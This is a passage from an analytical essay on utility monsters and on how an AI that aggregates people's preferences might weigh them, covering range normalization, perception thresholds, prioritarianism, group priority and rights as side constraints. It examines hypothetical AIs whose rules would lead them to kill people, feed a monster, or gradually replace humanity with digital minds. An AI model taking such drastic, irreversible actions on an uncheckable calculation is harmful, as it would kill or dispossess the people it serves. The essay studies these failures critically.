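| Alice gets the cookie | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Bob gets the cookie | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| No cookie, Alice lives | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No cookie, Alice dies | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The AI gives Alice a cookie if there is one. Otherwise it kills her, because Bob finds her irritating and would gain 0.1 utility from her death, which is more than the 0.05 she would lose.

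A defender of the rule could say that Alice doesn't value her life much, since by her own numbers she would accept almost a 95% risk of death for a chance at the cookie. But suppose we could measure her feelings directly and found that torture is worth 0 to her, death 5, ordinary life 10 and life with the cookie 100. Before the fixation, ordinary life was the best she could hope for, so her range was 10 and her stake in staying alive was 0.5, five times Bob's irritation. The fixation stretched her range to 100 and cut that stake to 0.05, though she is just as afraid of dying as before.

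In another case, two people, Fay and Gus, want the same things equally strongly, except that Fay also longs for the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars, which nobody can change. Suppose everything else spans 10 units for each of them and the stars add another 90 for Fay. If each person's full range is scaled to 1, everything else counts a tenth as much for Fay as for Gus. Relief from pain worth 2 units to either of them would count as 0.2 for Gus and 0.02 for Fay, so the AI would relieve Gus's pain before that of nine people like Fay.

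The rule favours Gus, who has fewer wishes, even though Fay's extreme wish might seem to make her the utility monster. The two would make the same decisions in every situation they could face, so the AI could find out about Fay's wish about the stars only by asking, and she would do better not to mention it.

### Which outcomes count as possible

In both cases, the problem comes from outcomes the AI can't bring about. It could therefore measure each person's range over only the options it can bring about, which would make Fay and Gus count equally. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives axioms for this version and for one that uses every conceivable alternative.

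Alice is worse off, however. When there is no cookie, the only options are that she lives or that she dies. Living scores 1 for her and dying scores 0, while Bob's scores are the reverse, so his irritation now counts as much as her life. If a second neighbour were also irritated, the sum would favour her death. With only two options, everyone who prefers one to the other has a stake of exactly 1, so maximizing the sum amounts to holding a majority vote.

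The same paper describes an example by the economist David Pearce in which four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child were left to die of a curable illness. If the list of options contains only these two, the four children's gains outweigh the fifth child's by 4 to 1. If the list also includes the death of each of the other children, one more toy is a tiny part of their range. If it is worth a thousandth of that range to each of them, their gains total 0.004, against nearly 1 for the sick child, and the AI provides the cure.

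Setting the scale using only the available options can also make the AI's choices cyclic. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Offered two options at a time, the AI picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. MacAskill and colleagues show that every statistical scale based only on the available options can produce such cycles.

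A longer list avoids the cycles, but somebody has to decide what goes on it. Suppose Alice and Bob could also spend their evening clearing the gutters. Alice is terrified of ladders and rates it −30, compared with 10 for the film, while for Bob it is as bad as the film. Both would much rather go for a walk, so they will never choose the gutters. But adding the option widens Alice's range from 10 to 40. Her scores become 1 for the film, 0.875 for the walk and 0.75 for home. The totals become 1, 1.625 and 1.75, so they now stay at home, as Bob wanted.

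*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow had pointed out this sensitivity to options that are worse for everybody. The axiom about redundant options doesn't prevent it, because no lottery over the other three evenings is as bad for Alice as the gutters. Anyone who can add outcomes to the list can therefore reduce a person's weight in the sum by adding one that person dreads.

Carol's case depends on the list in the same way. If only the streetlights are at stake, she loses by a thousand to one. But if the list includes dying, and Carol would really accept a one-in-three risk of death to keep the town dark, then dark skies are worth a third of her range. Her neighbours would accept a risk of only about 1 in 4,000 to get the lights, so the lights are worth about 0.00025 to each of them, or 0.25 altogether, and Carol wins. Her willingness to risk her life therefore helps her, even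 though naming a large number no longer does.

Someone like Dan, whose utility has no upper limit, has no best outcome to set at 1. If the AI assumes that he can live at most a billion years, each year is worth a billionth of his range, and another 50 years are worth 0.00000005. The AI would let him die 50 years early to spare someone else a headache worth a millionth of that person's range. Unlimited utility gives Dan an advantage when the AI adds up unscaled utilities, but this scaling gives his everyday interests almost no weight.

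One proposal is to set the scale with familiar outcomes instead of extreme ones. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the method as needing a "good" option at 1 and a "bad" one at 0, which are usually, but not necessarily, the best and the worst. Suppose the AI sets each person's death at 0 and ordinary life at 1. Alice's life is then worth as much as anybody's, but the cookie adds 18, as much as saving 18 lives. The familiar scale protects her from Bob but removes the upper limit on utility, so a being with strange enough wishes could again dominate the sum.

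### Changing one's own range

People can also gain weight in the sum by caring less about other things. If Alice got over her fear of ladders, her say over the remaining evenings would be four times as large. Suppose the garden plot makes up 4 of the 100 units in Ben's range and 6 of the 100 in Ann's. Ben can still win the plot by cultivating his desire for it until it is worth 9 units, which raises his stake to about 0.086 against Ann's 0.06. He could also win it by losing interest in half of everything else he cares about, which would raise his stake to about 0.077. A mind that runs as software might delete every wish except one and have its whole range at stake in that wish.

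People would often find it easier to lie about their utility functions. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalization can prevent this if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one party dictate the result. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* finds that lying need not be disastrous when people are dividing goods. If they report their utility functions strategically, one stable result is the division they would reach by trading in a market with equal starting incomes. This does much less harm than the contest in which everyone names the largest number they can.

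### Thermostats, feelings and power

Shulman and Bostrom consider methods that give every agent an equal say, and accept that these mostly prevent anyone from dominating through strong preferences. One of their objections is that such methods ignore a mind's complexity, so a digital thermostat might count as much as a person. Range normalization could make the thermostat count for far more in practice. Its only preference is for the right temperature, so its whole range is at stake whenever someone adjusts the heating. If cooling the room is worth a thousandth of each person's range, one thermostat that prefers the room warm outweighs 999 people who are too hot.

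Even if the AI excludes thermostats because nothing is good or bad for them, the problem remains for the simplest minds that do count. A being that wants only for someone to press a red button has a stake of 1 in the button, and every creature that barely qualifies counts in full. Rethink Priorities's median estimate put a shrimp's welfare range at 0.031 of a human's, so putting both on an equal scale would give the shrimp about 32 times as much weight as the estimate suggests.

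The designers could instead give simpler minds a smaller range. But if complexity increases a mind's weight, a mind far more complex than ours should presumably count for far more than we do. Unless the designers could justify capping the range at the human level, their rule would allow utility monsters again.

Shulman and Bostrom also object that equal-say methods leave out the emotions we use to judge how much someone wants something. A defender can answer that strong feelings usually affect people's choices, including the risks they will take, and that range normalization takes these choices into account. This works for comparing Carol's own desires with one another, but it doesn't help if she feels everything twice as strongly as her neighbour, because her choices would be the same either way. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that answering the first two objections might require studying which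 psychological features make a preference strong.

Their remaining objection is that powerful parties may reject the terms. If a country could do well without cooperating, it has little reason to join an arrangement that gives its citizens no more weight than people who have no alternative. One response is to base the weights on what the parties would agree to in bargaining. A utility monster would then get no more than its bargaining power allowed. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right. This approach also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power. An AI powerful enough to enforce its decisions might not need the consent of powerful parties, though its designers might need their help to build it.

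### Counting differences people can notice

Edgeworth proposed as a common unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, which he treated as equal for everyone. This unit does not assume that everyone's utility has the same range. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived a similar rule from axioms in 1975, and *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) shows how people's choices could reveal the unit.

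Their starting point is an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between coffee without sugar and coffee with one grain, or between one grain and two, but enough grains make a difference that anyone can taste. Psychologists call the smallest change a person can reliably detect a just-noticeable difference. They usually set the standard at identifying the larger amount 75% of the time. In the model, person $i$ chooses $x$ over $y$ only if

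$$u_i(x)-u_i(y)>\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the person's threshold. If we multiply Alice's utilities by a million, we have to multiply her threshold by a million too, so the number of noticeable steps between two outcomes stays the same.

Argenziano and Gilboa add one axiom about society, which they call consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, society prefers the change exactly when that person does, and regards it as too small to matter when that person can't tell the difference. So a change that one person can only just notice must also be only just noticeable for society, whoever that person is. They prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum,

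$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\delta_i},$$

which counts everyone's noticeable steps equally.

The rule matches some common judgments. A disabled person may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and a shop, while others hardly notice the distance, so the rule favours giving the disabled person the closer space. Similarly, it favours giving $100 to a poor person rather than a rich one, because the money makes a larger number of noticeable differences for the poor person.

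But this scale favours minds that make finer distinctions. Suppose Alice can tell apart 20 levels of comfort between freezing and pleasantly warm, and a digital mind can tell apart 20,000. The AI would give the mind's comfort 1,000 times as much weight as Alice's. That may be right if each step feels equally good. But the mind might have gained its extra levels by recording temperature to three more decimal places, which probably wouldn't make it a thousand times happier. Since software can presumably increase its precision much more easily than people can sharpen their senses, a digital mind could become a utility monster by upgrading its sensors.

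Argenziano and Gilboa's proof also assumes that everyone's utility is unbounded in both directions, so there is no limit to how many noticeable steps one being can gain. An AI could test the monster's claim on a just-noticeable-difference scale, but the scale gives no reason to expect the claim to fail.

### Whether equal scales answer the monster

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive relative utilitarianism by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposing preferences of equal strength on the 0-to-1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too. They acknowledge that measuring strength this way is a moral choice. It treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethics,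 not on scientific evidence.

The theorems therefore don't show that a utility monster is impossible. They start from preferences, and we can't tell from preferences alone how much anyone feels. Everybody could make exactly the same choices in two worlds even if, in the second, a single being felt everything a million times as intensely as the others. Range normalization would lead to the same actions in both worlds. Using it to estimate total welfare assumes that the monster doesn't exist, which is false in the second world. Someone could instead adopt it as a rule of fairness while admitting that the monster exists, but they would then give up on maximizing summed welfare, as they would with a common upper limit.

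Equal scales are easiest to defend as a way of sharing influence. Elections give everyone one vote regardless of who cares most, and range normalization also lets people put more of their influence on some issues than on others. Equal scales are much harder to defend as a measure of welfare, because they are as unfair as a common limit would be to a mind that can suffer more than a human. Lerner's argument from ignorance could support equal ranges only until we had evidence about a particular mind.

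Equal scales, like a common limit, don't stop someone from gaining influence by making copies. The anonymity axiom gives every individual the same weight, so each of Dr. Evil's copies that counts as an individual gets a full range from 0 to 1, unless the designers also adopt a remedy for copying such as a shared vote. Equal scales may even make copying more attractive, because a stripped-down mind with a single wish probably takes fewer resources to copy than a whole person, and its utility goes from 0 to 1 when that wish is granted.

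## Giving less weight to gains of the already well off

An AI could accept that a utility monster feels everything a million times as intensely as anyone else and still decline to feed it. Under prioritarianism, each further unit of welfare counts for less the better off its owner already is. The AI estimates each individual's welfare $w_i$, passes it through a function $g$, and maximizes

$$\sum_i g(w_i).$$

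According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), $g$ must always rise, so that a gain for anyone is an improvement, and must be strictly concave, which means it flattens as welfare grows. The square root and the logarithm are examples.

Parfit made the view prominent in a 1991 lecture, using a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family can move to a suburb, which suits their healthy child, or to a city, where their sick child can get treatment. Parfit gave the two children welfare of 25 and 9 in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. A plain sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might favour the city, but only if the priority is strong enough. Summing the square roots of the children's welfare still favours the suburb, by 8 to 7.63, and so does summing the logarithms. The city wins only if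 the function is at least about as curved as $-1/w$, which favours it by a small margin. An instruction telling an AI to give priority to the worse off is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how much priority to give.

### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Prioritarianism discounts welfare itself, in addition to the diminishing marginal utility of resources. To see how the two effects combine, take the being that got 100 times as much utility as an ordinary person from any share, and suppose again that it shares 1,000 units with 100 people whose utility is the square root of their units:

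| Function applied to welfare | Units for the being | Units for each person |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 990 | 0.1 |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 177 | 8.2 |
| $\ln w$ | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| $-1/w$ | 0.5 | 10.0 |

The logarithm produces equal shares because multiplying someone's welfare by 100 only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the being's efficiency no longer affects the division. With $-1/w$, the being gets less than anyone else because it needs so little to be well off. Its welfare is still about 68, compared with 3.2 for each person.

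This protection requires more information than a plain sum does, because the prioritarian choice depends on how well off people are as well as on how much they gain. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but it can change the prioritarian choice. With Alice's and Bob's original numbers for their evening together, the walk has both the highest sum and the highest sum of square roots. If we add 100 to each of Alice's numbers, the walk still has the highest sum, but staying home, which Bob wants, has the highest sum of square roots. People would therefore have a reason to tell the AI that they are miserable, whether or not they exaggerate what they would gain.

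The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism, since we could call $g(w)$ a person's utility and say that the AI adds up utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that $w$ must measure welfare independently of any moral ranking. If $g$ is the square root, a rise in welfare from 1 to 4 matters morally as much as a rise from 100 to 121, even though the first gain is 3 units and the second is 21.

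### How much the monster has to gain

Suppose ten people fall from a welfare of 100 to 1 for the sake of a monster that starts at 100. The monster has to gain enough to make up for their losses:

| Function | Combined loss of the ten | Welfare the monster must reach |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ (plain sum) | 990 | 1,090 |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 90 | 10,000 |
| $\ln w$ | 46.1 | $10^{22}$ |
| $-1/w$ | 9.9 | No amount is enough |

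With square roots, each person falls from 10 to 1, for a combined loss of 90, so the monster's square root has to rise from 10 to 100. With logarithms, only ratios matter. Each of the ten loses a factor of 100, so the monster has to gain a factor of $100^{10}$, which takes it from 100 to $10^{22}$. It can reach that level if its welfare has no limit. An unbounded concave function therefore raises the welfare a monster needs to outweigh the others' losses, but doesn't rule out utility monsters.

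The delay may be long enough for practical purposes. To justify eight billion people falling from 100 to 1, a monster would need a welfare of about $5\times10^{21}$ under square roots. Under logarithms it would need a number with 16 billion digits, which seems out of reach for any physical being. Smaller sacrifices are much easier to justify. If the ten people fell only from 100 to 90, the monster would have to reach just 287 under logarithms. Repeated sacrifices would require larger and larger gains, though, because each further loss counts for more. If the ten fell to 80, the monster would have to reach 931.

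The function $-1/w$ limits how much the monster's gains count because it is bounded above. However much welfare a being at 100 gains, its score can rise by at most 0.01, from −0.01 toward zero. One person's score falls by that much if their welfare drops from 100 to 50. The AI would therefore refuse to let one person fall to 49, even if the monster's welfare would rise to $10^{22}$ or beyond. Unlike a limit on utility, this function allows the monster's life to keep getting better. The monster's gains can still outweigh small losses, such as when the ten people fall only from 100 to 99 and the monster rises from 100 to 112.

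Logarithms also fail when welfare is zero or negative. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the AI would accept any finite loss to keep one person's welfare from reaching exactly zero. Some lives contain more suffering than happiness, so the AI also needs a function that handles negative welfare. Logarithms and square roots have no real values below zero, and $-1/w$ gives a life at −1 a higher score than any life worth living.

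The AI's designers could add a constant to everyone's welfare before taking the logarithm, but the logarithm would still be undefined for a being in deep enough misery. The function $1-e^{-w/k}$ is defined at every level of welfare, but it gives rapidly increasing weight to the worst off. Each time welfare falls by $k$ units, the weight of a small gain is multiplied by about 2.7.

### A being that is badly off and hard to help

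Priority for the worst off creates the opposite danger, a being that absorbs resources because it is miserable and barely benefits from them. Suppose a being has a welfare of −50, and each unit of resource raises it by only 0.01. It shares 1,000 units with 100 people whose welfare is again the square root of what they receive:

| Rule | Units for the miserable being | Units for each person |
|---|---|---|
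| Plain sum | 0 | 10 |
| $1-e^{-w/100}$ | 0 | 10 |
| $1-e^{-w/10}$ | 937 | 0.6 |
| Maximin | 1,000 | 0 |

Maximin is the most extreme form of priority. It compares outcomes only by the welfare of whoever is worst off. An AI that followed it would give the being the whole stock, raising it from −50 to −40. The third row is more worrying because its function still counts everyone's welfare. Changing $k$ from 100 to 10 moves almost the whole stock to a being that hardly benefits. Unlike the monster in *Negative Utility Monsters*, this being would get nothing under a plain sum.

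A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off individuals, then the third, and so on, but this doesn't remove the extremism. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and a group of other people all have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. A pill can either cure everybody else or keep Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under leximin, Darsh should get the pill, even if the group contains thousands of people.

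Limiting absolute priority to people below some threshold of a decent life would help only once everyone had reached that threshold. The miserable being would never reach it, so that being would still receive all 1,000 units.

*On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* describes prioritarianism as a compromise between utilitarianism and leximin, but objects that trivial benefits to enough of the best off can still outweigh a large benefit to the worst off. If each being's welfare is counted by its logarithm, about 46,000 beings at 10,000 who each gain 1 unit outweigh one person's fall from 100 to 1. A bounded function only raises the number of beings required. The paper finds that it is not easy to avoid this problem without giving the worst off absolute priority.

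### Refusing a gamble that everyone prefers

An AI rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, and under uncertainty a concave function can make it reject an option that everyone it serves prefers. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two people can either each have a welfare of 50 for certain or toss a coin for who gets 81 and who gets 25. The coin toss gives each an expected welfare of 53, so both prefer it if they want to maximize their expected welfare. An AI that maximizes the sum of the square roots of their welfare rejects the coin toss, because the total would be $9+5=14$ however the coin landed, compared with about 14.14 if both had 50.

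Gustafsson explains that this view, ex post prioritarianism, adjusts the welfare in each final outcome and then takes the expected total. Ex ante prioritarianism instead adjusts each person's expected welfare. Each person's expectation here is 53, and the two adjusted expectations add up to 14.56, so the AI accepts the coin toss. But it does so knowing that, whichever way the coin lands, it will rank the result below the safe option. If it could cancel the gamble after the toss, it would, and both people would get 50 despite having agreed to gamble.

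A plain sum avoids both problems because it ranks 106 above 100 both before and after the toss. The conflict affects every rule that treats moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement when the move narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. Any such rule must sometimes choose either an option that gives everyone lower expected welfare or one whose result it ranks lower in every case.

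A prioritarian can defend the refusal. If eight billion people each faced their own coin toss between 81 and 25, each would expect to gain, but about four billion would end up at 25. It isn't obviously wrong for an AI to protect those people from a gamble they wanted to take. The conflict disappears if people are as cautious about their own welfare as the AI is. Someone who, like the AI, ranks gambles by the expected square root of welfare prefers a certain 50 to the coin toss.

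This defence is weaker when only one person is involved. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve imagine a patient, whom the encyclopedia calls Anandi, with an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment. Doctors have to treat her before they know which she will develop. Depending on the impairment, treatment for the severe one would leave her at 4 or 7, and treatment for the slight one would leave her at 2 or 10. The second treatment has the higher expected welfare, 6 against 5.5, but the ex post AI chooses the first because its expected square root is higher, 2.32 against 2.29. This choice makes Anandi's prospects worse without helping anybody else.

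Some prioritarians respond by applying the function only where people's interests conflict. Another version scores each outcome by the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it. For one person, that level is their own welfare, so Anandi gets the treatment with the better prospects. For the two people with the coin, it is 49 whichever way the coin lands, so the AI still refuses their gamble. One drawback of this version is that the AI's choices can depend on the welfare of people it will not affect.

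### Replacing people with better-off beings

All these cases involve a fixed set of individuals. In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) argues that ordinary prioritarianism fails to protect humanity once an AI can choose who exists. He supposes that the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Replacing the human with the ten raises total and average welfare. It also raises the sum of the square roots of welfare, because each new being counts for ten times as much as the human did, so the ten together count for 100 times as much.

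Even an AI that ignored all welfare above the best human level would favour the swap, because ten lives at that level are worth more than one. The same reasoning favours each further swap until no humans are left. The AI could do this without killing anyone, by letting humanity shrink by a few births each year and giving the resources to digital minds.

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On the strong form of this view, replacing humanity with new beings isn't an improvement, because those beings would otherwise never have existed. Hong replies that the view also implies that the replacement wouldn't be worse, because it makes any two populations with different members incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

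*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) claims that many people who develop AI lean toward maximizing total well-being, and warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If Hong is right, converting those developers to ordinary prioritarianism wouldn't remove this danger.

### Giving priority to groups

Hong proposes applying the concave function to the total welfare of each group instead of each individual. If $W_h$ is the total welfare of humans and $W_s$ that of the super-beneficiaries, the AI maximizes

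$$g(W_h)+g(W_s).$$

As the second group becomes better off, its further gains count for less, and at some point another human life adds more to the total. In Hong's example, super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. If the AI maximizes the sum of the square roots of welfare, the best division gives them 1,000 times humanity's share, so humanity keeps 0.1%. If it sums logarithms instead, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. Hong's figures are correct, but with another function, $-1/W$, humanity would keep about 97%. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, square roots would leave humanity 0.01%, a division that Shulman and Bostrom also consider.

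A share of 0.1% can be too small to support even one human. Hong illustrates the replacement argument with a universe that can support 100 humans, which he admits is an underestimate. With square roots, the AI would still replace all 100. If each human has a welfare of 1, the score is 316.2 with no humans and 315.6 with one, because the ideal human population would be a tenth of a person. In a universe that could support eight billion, the AI would keep about eight million. With logarithms, it would always keep some humans, because a group with no welfare would score minus infinity. But it would have to keep some of every other group for the same reason, so the outcome depends on what counts as a group.

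The theory turns back into ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and it favours replacement again if humans and digital minds form one group. Between these extremes, the result depends heavily on the number of groups. Suppose the digital minds count as 100 groups because 100 companies built them to different designs. With logarithms, every group gets an equal share, so humanity's share falls from half to about 1%. Dr. Evil would then gain more by creating new groups than by copying himself.

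Hong suggests that group differences matter if they help explain large gaps in welfare, as the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He thinks a human minority among AIs with human-level welfare could also deserve special provision, even without such a gap, much as a minority that speaks its own language might deserve its own schools. For harder cases, he would consult our judgments about who should receive resources. He compares this to David Lewis's account of "what if" statements, which relies on how similar possible worlds are and uses our judgments about those statements to decide which similarities matter. A philosopher can work this way, but an AI that relies on the theory to judge who should receive resources couldn't apply it to a new kind of mind without already having those judgments.

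Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) gives less value to lives that resemble existing ones, so it can also favour a mixed world over one full of near-identical blissful minds. It avoids sharp boundaries between groups, but it needs a measure of how similar two lives are.

### A trillion poor people and ten royals

Giving priority to groups with less total welfare can disadvantage badly off individuals. Hong imagines a handful of extremely happy royals, the Few, and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, the Masses. A rare resource can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or add one person with an okay life to the Few. The Masses are so numerous that their total welfare is much higher, so they count as the better-off group. Hong concedes that his view favours giving the resource to the Few if $g$ is concave enough and the Masses are numerous enough.

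That result requires more curvature than a logarithm has. With logarithms, doubling a group's welfare adds the same amount to the score however large the group is, and one okay life wouldn't double the Few's total. But a logarithm still gives a bad result in a milder case. Suppose the Few are ten royals with a welfare of 100 each, and the new member would have 10. Adding the new member raises the Few's total by 1%, so it counts as much as raising the welfare of a trillion poor people by 1%.

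Hong considers measuring a group's welfare so that adding people to a large group matters less and raising its average matters more. Alternatively, he would accept the verdict, since humans are the Few compared with insects, and always favouring the Masses might mean giving insects everything. This explains why humans might want the rule, but it gives the trillion poor people no reason to accept it.

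The theory also makes choices depend on history. If ancient Egyptians were happy enough, their descendants have a slightly weaker claim to a chocolate bar today. Hong welcomes this because it can support reparations to groups that suffered in the past. But it would also weaken humanity's claim against super-beneficiaries, who would arrive with no past welfare. With logarithms, if humanity's past welfare equals what it could get from 20% of the available resources, its share of those resources would fall from 50% to 40%.

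### Whether to create the new beings at all

Hong also has to stop an AI from raising the score by creating new groups. Suppose a society with a total welfare of 1,000 starts to oppress its bald members slightly, so that they become a separate group. With square roots, the score rises from 31.6 to almost 44.7, although nobody is better off. Hong therefore treats worlds that contain different groups as incomparable. Dividing the society then makes the world neither better nor worse, even though the bald people have lost out, which Hong acknowledges is an unsavoury result.

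Hong applies the same principle to super-beneficiaries. Because humans already exist, he distinguishes three possible futures: humans continue alone, humans and super-beneficiaries live together, or super-beneficiaries replace humans. He can compare the second and third because both contain the same two groups over time, and the second is better if humanity's ideal share is large enough to support anyone. But the first can't be compared with either, so the AI has no reason to create super-beneficiaries or to avoid creating them.

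Incomparability limits the protection. Under the square-root version, an AI could create super-beneficiaries and then cut humanity's share of the available resources from 100% to 0.1%. By Hong's standard the world would not be worse, even though every human might be far worse off than if the AI had created nobody.

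## Accepting the monster's claim, or limiting what the AI may take

Some defenders of summed utility would leave the sum as it is and let the AI feed the monster. They deny that this would be wrong, mainly because they distrust the intuition that it is. As Parfit argued, nobody can imagine the monster's life, so nobody can feel how much it stands to gain.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Yetter Chappell explains that when we try to imagine the utility monster, we may instead picture a creature that can only become modestly happier than it already is. Sacrificing everyone to that creature would lower total utility, so it would be a terrible mistake even by utilitarian standards. Our judgment that the sacrifice is wrong would then be correct, but about a different creature from the one Nozick described. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner 2023) adds that people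 respond in much the same way to a million, a billion or a vastly larger number, so we should distrust intuitions about very large totals.

But we can't picture eight billion deaths either, so we may be underestimating the victims' losses as badly as the monster's gain. And even if we discard the intuition against feeding the monster, we still need a reason to feed it. That reason has to come from an argument for summing utility, such as Harsanyi's, which leaves open how much weight the monster's utility should get. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Humans are utility monsters*, one reader recommends being suspicious of any calculation that calls for drastic action, because an error in it leads to "particularly effective bad things". This seems right for an AI that is about to do something irreversible based on an estimate nobody can check.

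### Humans as the monster

In *Humans are utility monsters*, Phil Goetz isn't ready to count respect for utility monsters as a virtue of utilitarianism, but he thinks most people have always practised it. He imagines a world where everything happens for the benefit of one being, whose brain is far more developed than the million lesser minds around it. Multiplying both numbers by nine billion gives nine billion such beings and $9\times10^{15}$ others, roughly the situation of humans and ants. People planning a hydroelectric dam don't add up the losses to the squirrels in the valley. Goetz argues that anyone who defends this by pointing to human intelligence and emotional complexity is describing a utility monster and siding with it.

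Nozick and Russell made similar comparisons, but Goetz uses his to accuse the critics of inconsistency. The accusation is fair, but it doesn't show that people accept the sum, because ignoring the squirrels is different from adding up their losses and finding that ours are larger. Goetz points out that the sum might favour the animals. He suggests there may be $10^{20}$ nematodes. If each nematode's life counted for only $10^{-19}$ of a human's, together they would count for ten people, and the AI should let one person die to save them. People who find that absurd are objecting that the sum might not favour the monster, which in this comparison is humanity.

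Nozick remarked that arguments from consistency "do not say, once a conflict is shown, which view to change". We could grant the monster what we now take for ourselves, or take less from animals. Nozick preferred to take less, because he thought the extra pleasure Americans get from eating animals doesn't justify the practice.

### A monster in agony

Chappell argues more directly for accepting the monster's claim. His monster is the long-lived creature that starts in misery, and he first supposes that the AI, or whoever decides, is distributing resources that belong to nobody. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Maximizing summed utility therefore means giving everything to the monster, which Chappell finds very plausible. If he is right, it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everybody else's combined.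 He takes that alleged absurdity to be the distinctive complaint in Nozick's example, once we set aside general objections about rights and excessive demands.

The same judgment seems to hold when many people each give up something small. If everyone on Earth could end the monster's torment by going without electricity for one second a year, refusing would look callous.

A referee suggested a case where some people might still resist. The monster starts at −220 and nine others at −200. Each of ten resources can relieve the monster by 2 points or anyone else by 1. Giving the monster all ten leaves everyone at −200, while sharing them equally leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell would give the monster all ten. He thinks it unfair to treat people identically when one has greater needs and would benefit more.

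The argument is weaker when the monster is happy. Suppose one monster has a welfare of −1,000 and another has 1,000, and either would gain 500 if a hundred people gave up 1 unit each. Under a plain sum, both sacrifices are equally good, since each raises the total by 400. Someone who would make only the sacrifice that helps the suffering monster doesn't accept the plain sum. Chappell offers a prioritarian explanation of this preference, and thinks it should comfort utilitarians because they already have replies to prioritarians. But it only makes the objection less distinctive. An AI that maximizes the plain sum would still make the sacrifice for the happy monster, and people who object to that have no new reason to change their minds.

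Priority for the worst off can also create a monster. Chappell cites Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", which is so badly off that the slightest relief to it could justify great harm to everyone else. The miserable being that took 937 of 1,000 units under a sharply curved function was close to being a Priority Monster.

### From small sacrifices to deaths

Chappell then supposes that the resources belong to people who will die without them. To exclude effects on descendants, he assumes that there will be no future generations either way. Humanity can enjoy a last few years or end itself early to relieve the monster. He concedes that the utilitarian verdict is now "much less obviously correct", but he still considers it defensible. He suspects its critics of favouring whoever already has the resources, and asks why the monster should endure centuries of torture because humans had them first.

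That is a good question to ask someone with a surplus, but it has less force against someone who will die, because that person is defending their life, not just an advantage they happen to have. Chappell chose unowned resources for his main case to avoid objections about rights, and killing people brings those objections back.

An AI that adds up losses treats a small sacrifice by everyone as equal to a number of deaths with the same total loss. An hour from each of eight billion people comes to about 913,000 years, or 11,400 lives of 80 years. If every hour of life is worth the same, taking an hour from everyone is as great a loss as killing 11,400 newborns. Many people would object to the killing even though they would gladly give up the hour.

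Chappell and Meissner recount Parfit's argument that small amounts must add up. Suppose we think it better to give one person another year of life than to give any number of others another minute. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, making that choice once for each member gives everyone an extra year. Giving everyone else the minute each time would give everyone two years, so choosing the year each time leaves everybody worse off. The argument relies on each member getting the year once. With a utility monster, the monster gains and everyone else loses every time we repeat the trade.

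### Rights that a larger total can't override

Nozick would forbid the killing even if the monster's gains were as large as it claimed. In his theory, rights are side constraints, which no increase in total utility can override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives an example in which killing one innocent person is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three. The right still forbids killing that person, because the aim is not to minimize the number of killings.

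For an AI, this means restricting the available actions before adding anything up. Let $A$ be the set of actions that violate nobody's rights. The AI chooses

$$\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_o P(o\mid a)\sum_i u_i(o).$$

Subtracting a penalty from the sum for each violation would not have the same effect. If the penalty for each killing were a billion units, the AI would still kill people for a monster that gained two billion from each death. It would also kill one person to prevent three killings, since that would incur one penalty instead of three.

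These rights rest on what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person suffers and benefits. Nozick argues that we can't treat society this way, with some people bearing losses so that others gain more, because there is no social being who makes the sacrifice and enjoys the reward. He writes, "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." John Rawls had similarly charged in 1971 that utilitarianism treats many people as though they were one.

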